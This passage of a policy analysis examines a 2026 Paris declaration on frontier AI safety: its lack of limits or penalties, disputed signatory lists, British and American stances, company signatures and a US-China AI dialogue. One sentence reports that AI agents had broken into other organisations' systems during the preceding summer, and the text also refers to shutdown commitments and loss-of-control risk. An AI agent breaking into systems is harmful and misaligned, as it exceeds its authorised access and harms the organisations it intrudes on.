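CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The text supports this criticism because it sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories therefore promised to build an off switch without agreeing when anyone should use it. The Seoul commitments had at least required companies to set their own limits.

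The French announcement also sets no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed. Developers agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already admits testers may not have to change anything. The promise of strict compliance with national standards has no effect in countries without such standards.

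Mistral's past behaviour is another reason for caution. The company signed the Paris Call on AI safety, but as of December 2025 it had still not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

The French presidency somewhat overstated the declaration's novelty when it claimed that the text brought together, for the first time, companies' commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Companies had already made promises on the same risks at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The main new elements are the detail on shutdown, whistleblowers and incidents, and the fact that governments and companies put their names to one list of promises.

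Even with these faults, the declaration is far stronger on frontier AI than the Paris Statement. In February 2025 the summit's organiser had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction, but in November 2026 Macron wrote of "real risks to our collective security" and the declaration named loss of control. The French government had changed its mind about what a summit text should cover, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. France could produce a much better safety section without American agreement when it wanted to, so it is harder to blame the Paris Statement's thin one entirely on American negotiators.

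### Six governments or nine?

It is hard to say which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Stanciuc, writing on the evening of 10 November, also counted six countries, as did *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, from the Canadian technology publication BetaKit.

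The Dutch government published a different list earlier that day. It has the same six countries plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and gives 9 November as the date all nine signed.

The Dutch page should be taken seriously because it is an official document from a signatory and its wording matches the French presidency's copy where Canada's differs. The French and Dutch versions both list "verification" with transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where the meeting agreed that progress was urgent. The Canadian version omits the word, so Canada may have published a slightly earlier draft. Canada also said that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that it was updating the page, so three more countries could have endorsed it later.

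But the nine countries are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, and an official in The Hague could easily have copied a list of participants under the heading of signatories. The Dutch list also omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan, and all four civil society groups, which would be odd if it were a later, fuller version.

The British government's account does not settle the matter, because it does not mention signing anything. According to *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Burnham thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, and said that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also supported closer exchanges on risk but stressed that countries might supervise models in different ways, while Finland's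 president confirmed his country's support for the declaration.

The evidence is therefore not enough to state outright that Britain signed. More likely, six governments signed on the day and the Dutch page is mistaken about the other three. A government that wants to lead the world on AI standards would normally announce that it had signed a declaration about them. But a statement from Downing Street or an updated French list could show this explanation to be wrong.

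Six governments signed the Paris Call on AI safety, and all but France had already signed the Call for Control in September. The size of the meetings partly explains the drop from the 58 countries that signed in February 2025, since Macron hosted a huge summit then and had eight other leaders on a call in November. Still, Le Hénanff had told senators that France would move forward with the Europeans, and only three EU members signed. Al Bayan pointed out that the list of participants included no official EU representative.

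### London and Washington

If Britain did sign, Britain and the United States disagreed over one of these declarations for the first time, after making the same choice three times.

A British signature on the new declaration would weaken the argument that Paris split the West, because that argument depends partly on two governments having refused to sign. It would show that one of them had returned to a French-led text within 21 months, once that text dealt with national security and testing. It would also make Britain's official explanation from 2025 more believable, since Downing Street complained about governance and security, and the new declaration is better on both.

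One detail from 2025 doesn't fit this account. The Greek financial site Euro2day, citing the Financial Times, reported that someone close to the British government had found the wording of the Paris Statement too restrictive. Officials who held that view are unlikely to have been happier in 2026 with promises about shutdowns, liability and outside evaluation.

If Britain did not sign, it has made the same choice as the United States all four times, which strengthens the suspicion that it follows Washington on declarations. Burnham had reasons to be careful, including his need for American support at the G20. Yet Britain's 2025 refusal had not cut it off from France or from discussions of frontier risk. Burnham was on the call and offered to help.

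The American position is clearer, since Bessent took part but the United States did not sign. Attendance is a weak sign of agreement, because Vance attended the February 2025 summit and the United States refused to sign that declaration too. Bessent's attendance does show that the administration was willing to listen to a discussion of loss of control over AI, chaired by Macron, less than a week after the White House dismissed the French plan for the G7 as bureaucracy.

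American companies did not all follow their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call on AI safety. Google, Meta and xAI did not, though all three had signed Trump's White House accord in September. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call of the two. At least three American companies were therefore still willing, after the 2025 refusal, to make an international promise that Washington would not join.

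That only partly answers BetaKit's doubts about how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China. A company's promise to switch off its own models places no legal duty on its competitors.

### Talking to Beijing

In September 2026, while Le Hénanff was trying to persuade the G7, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. American officials planned to discuss safety warnings and testing methods, much the same subjects that France had in mind for its group.

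The administration therefore can't have objected simply to discussing AI risk with foreigners. Its stated reasons for avoiding international bodies don't explain its choices either. At the UN, Lauren Lovelace had objected to authoritarian influence and offered to work with like-minded nations instead. Yet Washington turned down a proposal from the G7, a group of like-minded nations, and opened talks with China, the most powerful authoritarian government.

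Two differences probably matter more. In a dialogue between two countries, American officials can decide case by case what to disclose, and there is no joint body to test American models or publish the results. China also has advanced models of its own, so the United States can learn something from a Chinese warning and has reason to fear a Chinese accident. The other members of the G7 have fewer leading companies and less to offer in exchange. (A dialogue is also cheap to announce, and this one has yet to produce an agreed test or a shared incident report in public.)

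This preference was already visible in February 2025. It explains the refusal in Paris and the failure of the G7 group equally well, so the refusal need not have caused the failure.

The US-China dialogue weakens the claim that the United States abandoned frontier risk governance, but it will disappoint anyone who wanted the West to act together. France, Canada and the other signatories of the Paris Call on AI safety are not part of the dialogue, and neither the United States nor China, the two countries with the most powerful AI industries, signed the call.
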